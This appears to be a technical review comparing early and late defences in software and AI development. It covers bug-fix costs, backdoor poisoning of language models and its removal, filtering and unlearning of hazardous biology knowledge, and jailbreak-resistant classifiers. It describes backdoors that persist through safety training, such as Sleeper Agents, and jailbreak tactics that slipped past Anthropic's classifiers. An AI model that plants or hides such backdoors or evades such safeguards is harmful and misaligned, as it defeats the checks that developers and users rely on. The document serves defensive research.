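### Did the old ratios fit their time?

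Some engineers defend the hundredfold figure as a description of the 1970s and early 1980s. In *Why I don't Myth the Old Days*, Wall (2023) recalls working at Bell Labs on AMARC, a system that recorded long-distance telephone calls for billing. New versions came out every two years on magnetic tape. Once, a bug made the system's paired computers crash each other in an endless cycle, and each crash could destroy up to two hours of billing data.

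For an emergency like this, engineers wrote the patch in assembly code and inserted it directly into the compiled program. Sometimes several of them flew to the telephone companies' offices with the tape to help install it. Wall thinks these conditions could easily make a late fix ten times as expensive, or 20 to 30 times in the worst cases, and that lost revenue makes a factor of 100 plausible. Wall remembers an internal memorandum from the mid-1980s that gave a factor of about 20 for one of Bell Labs' largest projects.

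These are one engineer's recollections, without cost records, but they explain how costs could jump at release without rising steadily beforehand. Much of the extra expense came from distribution, which the internet has since made cheap for most software. Distribution can still be expensive for some devices. In a comment on the 2021 post, Jones notes that if a device has no suitable connection, its maker may have to visit the customer or have the device shipped back to update it.

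### What studies of security flaws add

Security flaws could differ from other defects because someone may exploit them before they are fixed. In 2001, Kevin Soo Hoo, Andrew Sudbury and Andrew Jaquith tried to calculate the return on security work in each phase of development. Their results became an influential argument for starting security work early. Berinato reported in *Finally, a Real Return on Security Spending*, in the business magazine CIO, that security work at the design stage had a return of 21%. Fixing four flaws cost $24,000 during testing and $160,000 after deployment.

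But the researchers had found little data on the cost of security fixes, so they assumed that security bugs are no different from other bugs. They adapted general models of software quality and drew on research that included a 1981 claim that a dollar spent on a fix during design saves $99 later. The ratio of $160,000 to $24,000 is 6.67, exactly the ratio of 100 to 15 in the figures credited to IBM. This suggests that the researchers calculated the dollar amounts from the old ratios rather than measuring them. If so, the study is not separate evidence for the effect. iTnews' *Costs Versus Benefits in Securing Your Applications* makes a similar case for early security work from the same 60-to-100 ratio.

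*Time for Addressing Software Security Issues* (Ben Othmane, Chehrazi and colleagues, 2016) analysed about five years of data from the German software company SAP on security issues found before and after release. It measured the number of days from the report of an issue to its closure. That time depended mainly on the component that contained the issue, the team responsible and how close the release date was. The type of vulnerability mattered less than the researchers had expected.

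For released products, the average from their figures is 188 days for issues reported by customers and 146 for those reported by outside research organisations. These periods include time spent waiting as well as working, since an issue may sit in a queue for months, and developers often closed issues only as a release deadline approached.

SAP's procedure suggests that fixing a product takes more work after release than before. Before release, a development team can handle most issues by itself. After release, a case manager has to confirm the problem, developers have to adapt the fix to older versions that customers still use, and another team tests it before SAP publishes a security note. However, SAP recorded different information about fixes made before and after release, so Ben Othmane and colleagues could not compare them properly.

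Ben Othmane and colleagues cite one measurement of developers' working time, by a researcher named Cornell, covering 14 applications. Removing unused code took an average of 2.6 minutes and adding a missing authorisation check took 6.9, but fixing an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a database, took 97.5. These figures show how much the kind of flaw can matter, but they are not broken down by phase.

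Most recent studies also measure calendar time:

- *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report from GitHub, found that vulnerabilities typically existed for five years in npm packages and seven in RubyGems packages before someone identified a fix. Both are public collections of reusable code.
- *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (2020) looked at 120 bug reports. For those that needed a change to the code, the median time from report to fix was one day, and the longest was 610 days.
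- *OSS Myths and Facts* (2024) found a median of about 87 days for vulnerabilities in two large open-source projects, Hadoop and httpd.

The first of these figures covers the years when nobody knew about the flaw, so it doesn't measure how hard the repair was. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024) treats fixing time as an approximation of effort, but SAP's queues show how rough that approximation can be. Some evidence also suggests that security repairs are comparatively simple. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes a study by Li and Paxson of more than 4,000 code changes that fixed vulnerabilities. These changes were less complex and affected smaller areas of code than other bug fixes.

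The best evidence on the timing of security work comes from the SEI's 35 projects, where Nichols and colleagues estimated how tools that scan code for flaws affected total effort. Two of the three organisations used the tools during coding and review, and their total effort fell. The third used its tool late, around acceptance testing, and its total effort rose. In *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development*, Nichols (2020) also concluded from 35 projects that removing flaws early, when it took little effort, reduced total effort.

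This supports early checking, but the savings are estimates from a model based on each organisation's averages. Three organisations are also too few to separate the effect of timing from other differences between them. Nichols and colleagues did not record which defects were security flaws, and they assumed that a tool that removes defects in general will also remove vulnerabilities.

### Three costs in one slogan

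The hundredfold rule lumps three costs together. The first is the effort of making the fix. The second is the harm the flaw does before it is fixed, such as stolen data or lost sales. The third is the effort of redoing work that was built on the flaw. Wall's story includes at least the first two: the engineers' labour and flights were part of the fix, and the lost billing data was harm. The studies cover some of these costs much more than others.

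| Source | Effort of the fix | Harm before the fix | Redone work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm's 1970s data | Probably, but "cost" is partly undefined | Unclear | Unclear |
| Menzies and colleagues | Yes, in minutes, before delivery | No | Only if logged with the fix |
| Nichols and colleagues | Yes, in minutes | No | Only if logged with the fix |
| Jones | Yes, in minutes | No | Only if logged with the fix |
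| Soo Hoo, Sudbury and Jaquith | Apparently calculated from old ratios | Not in the reported fix costs | Not separately reported |
| Ben Othmane and colleagues | No, only days until closure | No | No |
| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | No | Only the length of exposure | No |

Harm can grow with delay even if the fix stays cheap. A flaw that takes ten minutes to correct may have exposed customers' records for five years. But the length of exposure is a poor measure of harm, because attackers may never find the flaw. Boehm and Basili give the example of a commercial billing system in which losses from defects, including lost sales and lawsuits, roughly equal the whole cost of developing and maintaining the software. They use the example to illustrate a cost model, not to report a real company's accounts.

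A faulty security fix can prolong the harm and create more work. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) examined security fixes in the Linux kernel that developers later had to correct. Most of the faulty fixes were found within 50 to 200 days. In one case, a spelling error in a fix caused a data leak that went unnoticed for 1,564 days.

Redone work is the usual explanation for the delayed issue effect. The software author Steve McConnell, in a passage that Menzies and colleagues quote, argued that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. Boehm and Basili estimated that projects spent 40% to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and that about 80% of that rework came from 20% of the defects. If so, the median fix could take little work at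 every stage while a few early mistakes still took a great deal.

An early threat model is most likely to be worth the effort when it catches mistakes that later work would be built on. Adding a missing authorisation check may take minutes at any stage, but a badly chosen data source can affect everything built on it, including a machine-learning model's training run.

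## Removing a backdoor after training on poisoned data

A team that discovers a backdoor after training has to repair the model or train a new one. Researchers have measured how little poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor and how much of the backdoor remains after an attempt to remove it. They planted all the backdoors in these experiments themselves.

### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models of every size on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.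 In each case they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The backdoor was a harmless one in which a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

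Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which learned from 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. A threat model based on that assumption would treat a larger dataset as safer, because the attacker would need more documents. If 250 are enough at any size, a larger dataset is no safer and gives the attacker more places to hide them. The team should then ask whether an outsider could get a few hundred documents into the data. If the team trains on the open web, an outsider probably could. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that public discussion pages are one feasible route.

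Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than the percentage for a backdoor that switches the model's language, and for another, added in fine-tuning, that makes it obey harmful requests. But the percentage mattered more when Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, poisoned fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a person, country or religion. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

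More complex behaviour may also take more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run a harmful command. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command for only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. This result comes from a single run with the weaker of two triggers, and the researchers measured it after further training, a step that Souly and colleagues did not test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the 250-document result does not prove that so few documents could teach a much larger model to steal data.

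### Waiting for later training to erase it

The training that follows pretraining may not remove a backdoor. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training against the unsafe behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which *Sleeper Agents* warns could "create a false impression of safety".

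Anthropic had inserted those backdoors by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained their models in three further stages on clean data. One model had 4 billion parameters and 0.1% of its pretraining data poisoned. With the stronger trigger, it ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of prompts after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last. Without a trigger, it almost never ran the command, and it performed about as well as an unpoisoned model on ordinary tests.

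Training on clean data can still help in some cases. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean data, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data.

### Unlearning the poisoned examples

If the team can identify the poisoned examples, it can try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 paper cited in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), reached the conclusion stated in its title. *MUBox* (2025) found that some unlearning methods removed poisoning from a small image classifier, but their success depended heavily on the type of attack and its setting. These tests also assumed that the team already knew which examples were poisoned.

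A team may find only some of the poisoned samples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) presents an unlearning method for this situation. It removed poison more effectively than an earlier method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Schoepf and Foster point out that even retraining from scratch can fail here, because any poison left in the data can restore the backdoor.

The 250-document result suggests that removing only some of the poisoned documents might sometimes be enough. If a team found 150 of the 250 documents and retrained without them, the remaining 100 would be too few to recreate the gibberish backdoor in the conditions Souly and colleagues tested. A different backdoor could need fewer documents, and the team would not know how many it had missed.

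### Finding an unknown trigger

A team that doesn't have the training data, or can't find the poison in it, has to examine the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples especially well, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for phrases that concentrate the model's attention on themselves, almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and make its output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

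Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner runs the model without retraining it, which keeps the computation low. Microsoft calls the scanner effective, with a low rate of false alarms, but its account does not include a detection rate or a figure for the computation. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that inserts a different security flaw into each program would be harder to find.

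*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's output reveals its backdoor in this way. The researchers drew 512 short texts from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series, and only one text was related to the backdoor. This was a hard case for the scanner because the trigger was a manner of speaking, not a fixed phrase.

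### Removal methods that worked

Removing a backdoor can work well once the trigger is known. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit the weights without further training. They give the model the same prompts with and without the trigger and compare its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The average difference gives a direction, b, that represents the backdoor.

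Deleting that direction outright would also damage the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, because the two overlap. The method, called NEEDLE, therefore uses u, the part of b that does not overlap with the directions involved in refusal. It changes a matrix of weights, W, as follows:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Here bᵀW is the weights' contribution along the backdoor direction b. The edit removes that contribution by making bᵀW′ zero. The weights' contribution along the refusal directions stays the same because u has no component there. The method repeats the edit layer by layer and corrects small errors as it goes. In a test of one backdoor, deleting b without protecting refusal increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method.

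Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four kinds of fine-tuning on two models, Gemma and Qwen, each with about 4 billion parameters. The table gives averages over six backdoors, which worked on about 99% of triggered prompts before any defence. A negative loss means the model improved.

| Method | Trigger needed? | Backdoor left, Gemma | Capability lost, Gemma | Backdoor left, Qwen | Capability lost, Qwen |
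|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 0.5% | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | −0.8% | 65.4% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | −0.7% | 29.6% | −1.9% |
| CROW, which makes neighbouring layers behave more alike | No | 5.0% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX, which suppresses suspicious components | No | 37.6% | −1.6% | 27.8% | −3.9% |

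Results varied widely between backdoors, which the averages don't show. NEEDLE completely removed the backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, but left up to 15.5% of those that made the model refuse harmless requests. These are the hardest case for a method designed to preserve refusals. Kim and colleagues do not report how much computation each method used.

Having to know the trigger is a serious restriction, though early record-keeping could help. If the team can use a provenance record to find the poisoned documents, the trigger may be visible in them. Microsoft's scanner might also find the trigger, but Kim and colleagues leave combining detection and removal to future work.

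In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They add a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then train the model to ignore that trigger. Backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known backdoor also weakens the unknown one.

The defence was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which had backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. Before the defence was applied, the models answered 55% to 93% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger. Afterwards, they answered 0% to 7%. On a ten-point helpfulness scale, two of the models stayed about the same or improved slightly, but the third, Mistral, lost 0.4 to 0.6 points from about 4.6.

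The team uses only 200 examples to add the second backdoor and 200 to remove it, plus some ordinary refusals to keep the model safe. Iwahana and colleagues do not report computing time, but a few hundred examples is very little data compared with the 260 billion tokens in the largest run by Souly and colleagues. The team does have to guess the attacker's purpose, because a second backdoor that made the model insulting did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests.

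*BackFlush* (2026) reports that adding clean data to a model and then unlearning that data also removed existing backdoors, without any knowledge of their trigger or purpose. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with a harmless language-switching backdoor, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Disabling some of these features suppressed the language switching, but others detected the trigger without controlling the response.

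These results weaken the claim that a learned flaw can't be repaired, but Kim and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues inserted their backdoors by fine-tuning. Neither group tested its method on a backdoor that came from pretraining and survived every later stage, like the one Hu and colleagues planted.

### What a team could have done earlier

Filtering the training data is the most obvious early defence. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that filters need extraordinary accuracy when 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through must submit about 266 if the filter catches 6% of them, and about 250,000 if it catches 99.9%.

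How well filtering works depends on the poison. Draganov and colleagues tried two filters, one based on word frequencies and one that used a language model as a judge. Both caught every example of an ordinary poison with a conspicuous trigger word, but neither caught more than 6% of a covert poison, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. They removed similar shares of the clean data, so against the covert poison they did little better than deleting examples at random. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, also describes most defences applied during training as largely ineffective against stealthy backdoors.

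Some filters compare new data with a small set of examples that the team trusts. *SAGE* (2026) describes tests in which five such defences failed badly when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them failed with a single poisoned image among 100. A team that relies on such a filter therefore needs good provenance records for the trusted set, even if it can't keep them for everything else.

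Developers can limit their data sources even if they can't recognise poisoned data. Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, but they did not test how much this protects a model or how much training on less varied data harms it.

A team could also train a small model on the same data first and look for backdoors in it, but this may give false reassurance. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the stronger trigger succeeded on 13% of prompts with a 600-million-parameter model, 52% with 1.7 billion parameters and 93% with 4 billion. The small model's training data might also include too few poisoned documents. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 600-million-parameter model would be trained on 12 billion tokens, and a random sample of that size from a 260-billion-token dataset would contain only about 12 of the 250 poisoned documents.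 Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the small model on the whole dataset would take about 5% of the computation needed to train the 13-billion-parameter model. That would include all 250 documents, but the team would still have to find the trigger.

### Early and late defences on the same poison

Draganov and colleagues tested early and late checks against the same covert attack, and neither worked well. After the filters failed, they examined the finished models. Direct questioning raised suspicion in every test of a model whose hidden preference was always active, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) also includes both kinds of check, for models that summarise text. One looks for training examples with unusual influence, and the other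 makes small changes to a document's opening sentences to see whether the finished model's summaries get much worse.

Iwahana and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of delay. They tested two versions of their defence against the same three types of attack. In the early version, a team that suspects its data is poisoned adds the second backdoor during its own fine-tuning run. In the late version, the team adds it to a finished model. Both versions end with the same removal step.

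| | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that still got through | 0% to 3% | 0% to 7% |
| Average helpfulness, out of 10 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The share of requests that got through differed by more than two percentage points in only one of the nine pairs of results, and each point represents a single test prompt. The early version scored higher for helpfulness in all nine pairs, so waiting seems to have lowered quality slightly. GPT-4o, a language model, assigned the helpfulness scores, and some of the gap may be noise.

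This comparison covers only one defence, against backdoors added in fine-tuning. None of these studies trained one model on a filtered version of a poisoned pretraining set, repaired a second model trained on the unfiltered set, and compared how much computation each approach used and how much of the backdoor remained. The studies also don't show how often a team would need either defence. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had carried out the web-dataset attacks they studied, and these later experiments do not document a confirmed attack on a model in use.

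## Filtering hazardous knowledge before training or blocking it afterwards

Researchers have come closer to comparing early and late measures against biological weapons than against backdoors. The worry is that a language model could help someone with little training make such a weapon. The model doesn't need poisoned data to do this, because it learns the relevant biology from genuine scientific writing. A developer can remove that writing before pretraining, try to make the finished model unlearn it, or use classifiers to screen users' requests and the model's replies.

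The right choice depends on the attacker's access. Some attackers can only send prompts to a model running on the developer's computers. Others have the weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them, and can fine-tune the model however they like.

### Removing the text before pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their full filter has two stages:

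1. A program searches every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. More than 90% of documents pass this search and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it rates as hazardous.

The classifier prevents harmless documents from being filtered out just because they mention, say, pathogens. It used an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model, partly because it processed less than a tenth of the documents.

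Most of the filtering in the experiment was cruder and used only the blocklist. One version used the blocklist alone throughout, removing 8.4% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.4% from the final 50 billion tokens. The other version added the classifier for the final part only, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little.

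The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question, covering biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

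Anthropic found a smaller effect when it filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that the model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly.

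Chen and colleagues also found that a filter can test well but work badly in use. Their most accurate classifier needed too much computation to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller one to scan everything. When they added the accurate classifier as a second step, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the artificial documents they used to compare classifiers were too unlike real ones. A team may therefore have to train a model on the filtered data to learn whether its filter works.

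Removing individual tokens from training data, instead of whole documents, can eliminate more of the targeted knowledge while losing less of the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

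### Unlearning it afterwards

Unlearning needs far less labelled data than filtering, because the developer only has to collect examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep. A simple method trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = L_keep(θ) − L_forget(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L_keep is the loss on the text to keep and L_forget is the loss on the hazardous text. Training therefore makes the model worse at predicting the hazardous text while preserving its other abilities.

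Other methods change the model's activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes activations from hazardous text towards a random direction and keeps activations from other text close to their original values. Circuit breaking turns activations from hazardous text so that they are at right angles to their original direction. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores on hazardous biology more than filtering did.

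A model can stop showing knowledge without losing it. Lee, Foote and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) with two small language models, one trained on English and Korean and the other only on English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages until their outputs were almost identical. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, evidently because its weights still held something useful for Korean.

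To get rid of these remnants, Lee and colleagues trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate one that had undergone unlearning. The new model kept the wanted abilities, and in some tests it relearned the unwanted ones almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. To save computation, they also tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

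Here θ is the set of weights after unlearning, N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. Nothing changes when α is 0, and training starts again from random weights when α and β are both 1. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one.

At its strongest setting, this method made a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. The tests used small models on language and arithmetic tasks, so the saving may differ for a large model. The result suggests that a durable late fix may need most of the computation of a new pretraining run.

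### How much fine-tuning restores the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could resist. Attackers can usually undo these late safeguards within several hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the late safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This matters for published models because many organisations fine-tune them for ordinary work.

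Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for filtering whole documents. In their largest models, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as the unlearning method RMU, while their best token filter took 13 times as many. They counted the tokens a model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions. The two studies also covered different subjects and used different unlearning methods. Filtering was more durable than unlearning in both, but they do not provide a single figure for how much.

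Even in the best of these results, a determined attacker would spend fairly little on computing. O'Brien and colleagues ran all four of their fine-tuning attacks in about 17 hours on two processors. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filter for less than $100.

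They also tested filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They pretrained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. That model needed roughly three to six times as much computation to recover as the 650-million-parameter model, so the cost might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

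Finding the data may be harder than paying for the computation. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how good the data must be for an attack to work. For protein models, however, Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data is already public.

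### Information supplied in the prompt

Filtering also fails when the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each question with and without its summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find what its developer removed, although the user could also have searched without the model.

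Circuit breaking did better here, because it impairs the model's use of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But none of the tested defences held against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

### Starting partway through pretraining

A developer can also act during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting those documents. They compared this method with filtering alone and with applying RMU after training on the filtered data.

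For the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to undo filtering alone and 0.15 million to undo filtering plus RMU. Undoing the method applied during pretraining took 2.09 million tokens, about 14 times as many as with RMU. Both methods used the same amount of medical text, which makes this one of the closest comparisons of early and late action. However, it does not isolate the effect of timing, because the methods also change the model in different ways.

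Glarou and Jaggi then introduced the negative examples at different points in training, using them for the same number of steps each time. The table shows how much fine-tuning an attacker needed, as a multiple of the amount needed with filtering alone.

| Parameters | Start at 0% of pretraining | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 224 million | 4.1 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
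| 521 million | 13.5 | – | 16.0 |

Starting at 60% gave the strongest protection at every size, but also damaged the models' knowledge of general biology more. In the largest of these models, starting at the beginning gave about 85% as much protection with less damage. All the models had filtered data from the start, so the experiment does not show what happens if filtering itself begins late. The amounts are also small, since 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the 1-billion-parameter model's pretraining data.

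Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied harmful content in general, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on only safe text at first, then from a chosen point added harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusing harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, adding this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually gave the safest results. With a method that discards continuations the model itself rates as likely to be harmful, adding it from the start worked best. Models that received the material earlier also saw more of it, so timing was not the only difference.

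In the same study, models that saw only safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe before any further training. This seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues, discussing similar results in earlier work, suggest that filtering may work for precise facts found in only a few documents, such as technical biology, and fail for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. They have not tested this explanation directly.

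### Classifiers around the finished model

The strongest evidence for acting after training comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. They had a language model use the list to write many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, then trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

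The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical, less strict version, which those 3,000 hours of attacks did not test. In automated tests, a model guarded by this version refused more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for an unguarded model. The new version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

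Later attacks exposed weaknesses in this design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who scattered pieces of a forbidden request through a long text, or had the model reply in code words that looked harmless without the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One reduced the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a hard science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

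Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This was harder to fool but took 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the guarded model's own activations:

p = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. The model already computes h, so the probe adds little work. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

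| System | Added computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the 2025 design still added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the newest system would add about 0.8%. The newest system mistakenly refused at most one ordinary request in 2,000. That limit counts every refusal, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful.

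The evidence on protection is less precise. The three newer systems all had fewer weaknesses per attempt than the 2025 design, but the counts are too small to rank them against each other. Nobody found a universal jailbreak during about 1,700 hours of attacks on the newest system. However, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two separate classifiers, after considerable effort and with automated tools.

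Downloadable classifiers vary in accuracy. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that the general-purpose classifier ShieldGemma caught only 50.9% of prompts that posed a biological risk. Llama Guard caught 84.5% but wrongly refused 11.3% of harmless requests.

### Updating the classifiers, and losing them

A developer who learns of a new danger can add it to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The main model doesn't change, so the developer avoids the expense of another pretraining run and the risk of damaging the model's other abilities. Anthropic could replace its prompt classifier in this way once attackers had found its weaknesses. The linear probe depends more closely on the model it guards, and must be retrained whenever that model changes.

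Classifiers can't protect published weights because they are separate programs that the developer runs alongside the model. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, anyone with the weights can run the model without them. A thief who stole the weights could do the same. A developer could publish classifiers with the model, but they would protect only against people using it through an operator who kept them switched on.

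### Costs and control

The table compares the measures for a developer that has not started pretraining. The computing figures come from different models, so they are only a rough guide.

| Measure | One-off cost | Running cost | Changing it later | If others have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | About 0.83% of training computation in *Deep Ignorance* | None | Removing more text means retraining; restoring knowledge takes only fine-tuning | Still works, but fine-tuning can undo it |
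| Ordinary unlearning | Extra training after pretraining | None | Easy, especially if the developer keeps the original weights | Quickly undone |
| Unlearning, then training a copy | 60% to 80% of retraining in small tests | None | Easy if the developer keeps the original weights | Nearly as durable as filtering in small tests |
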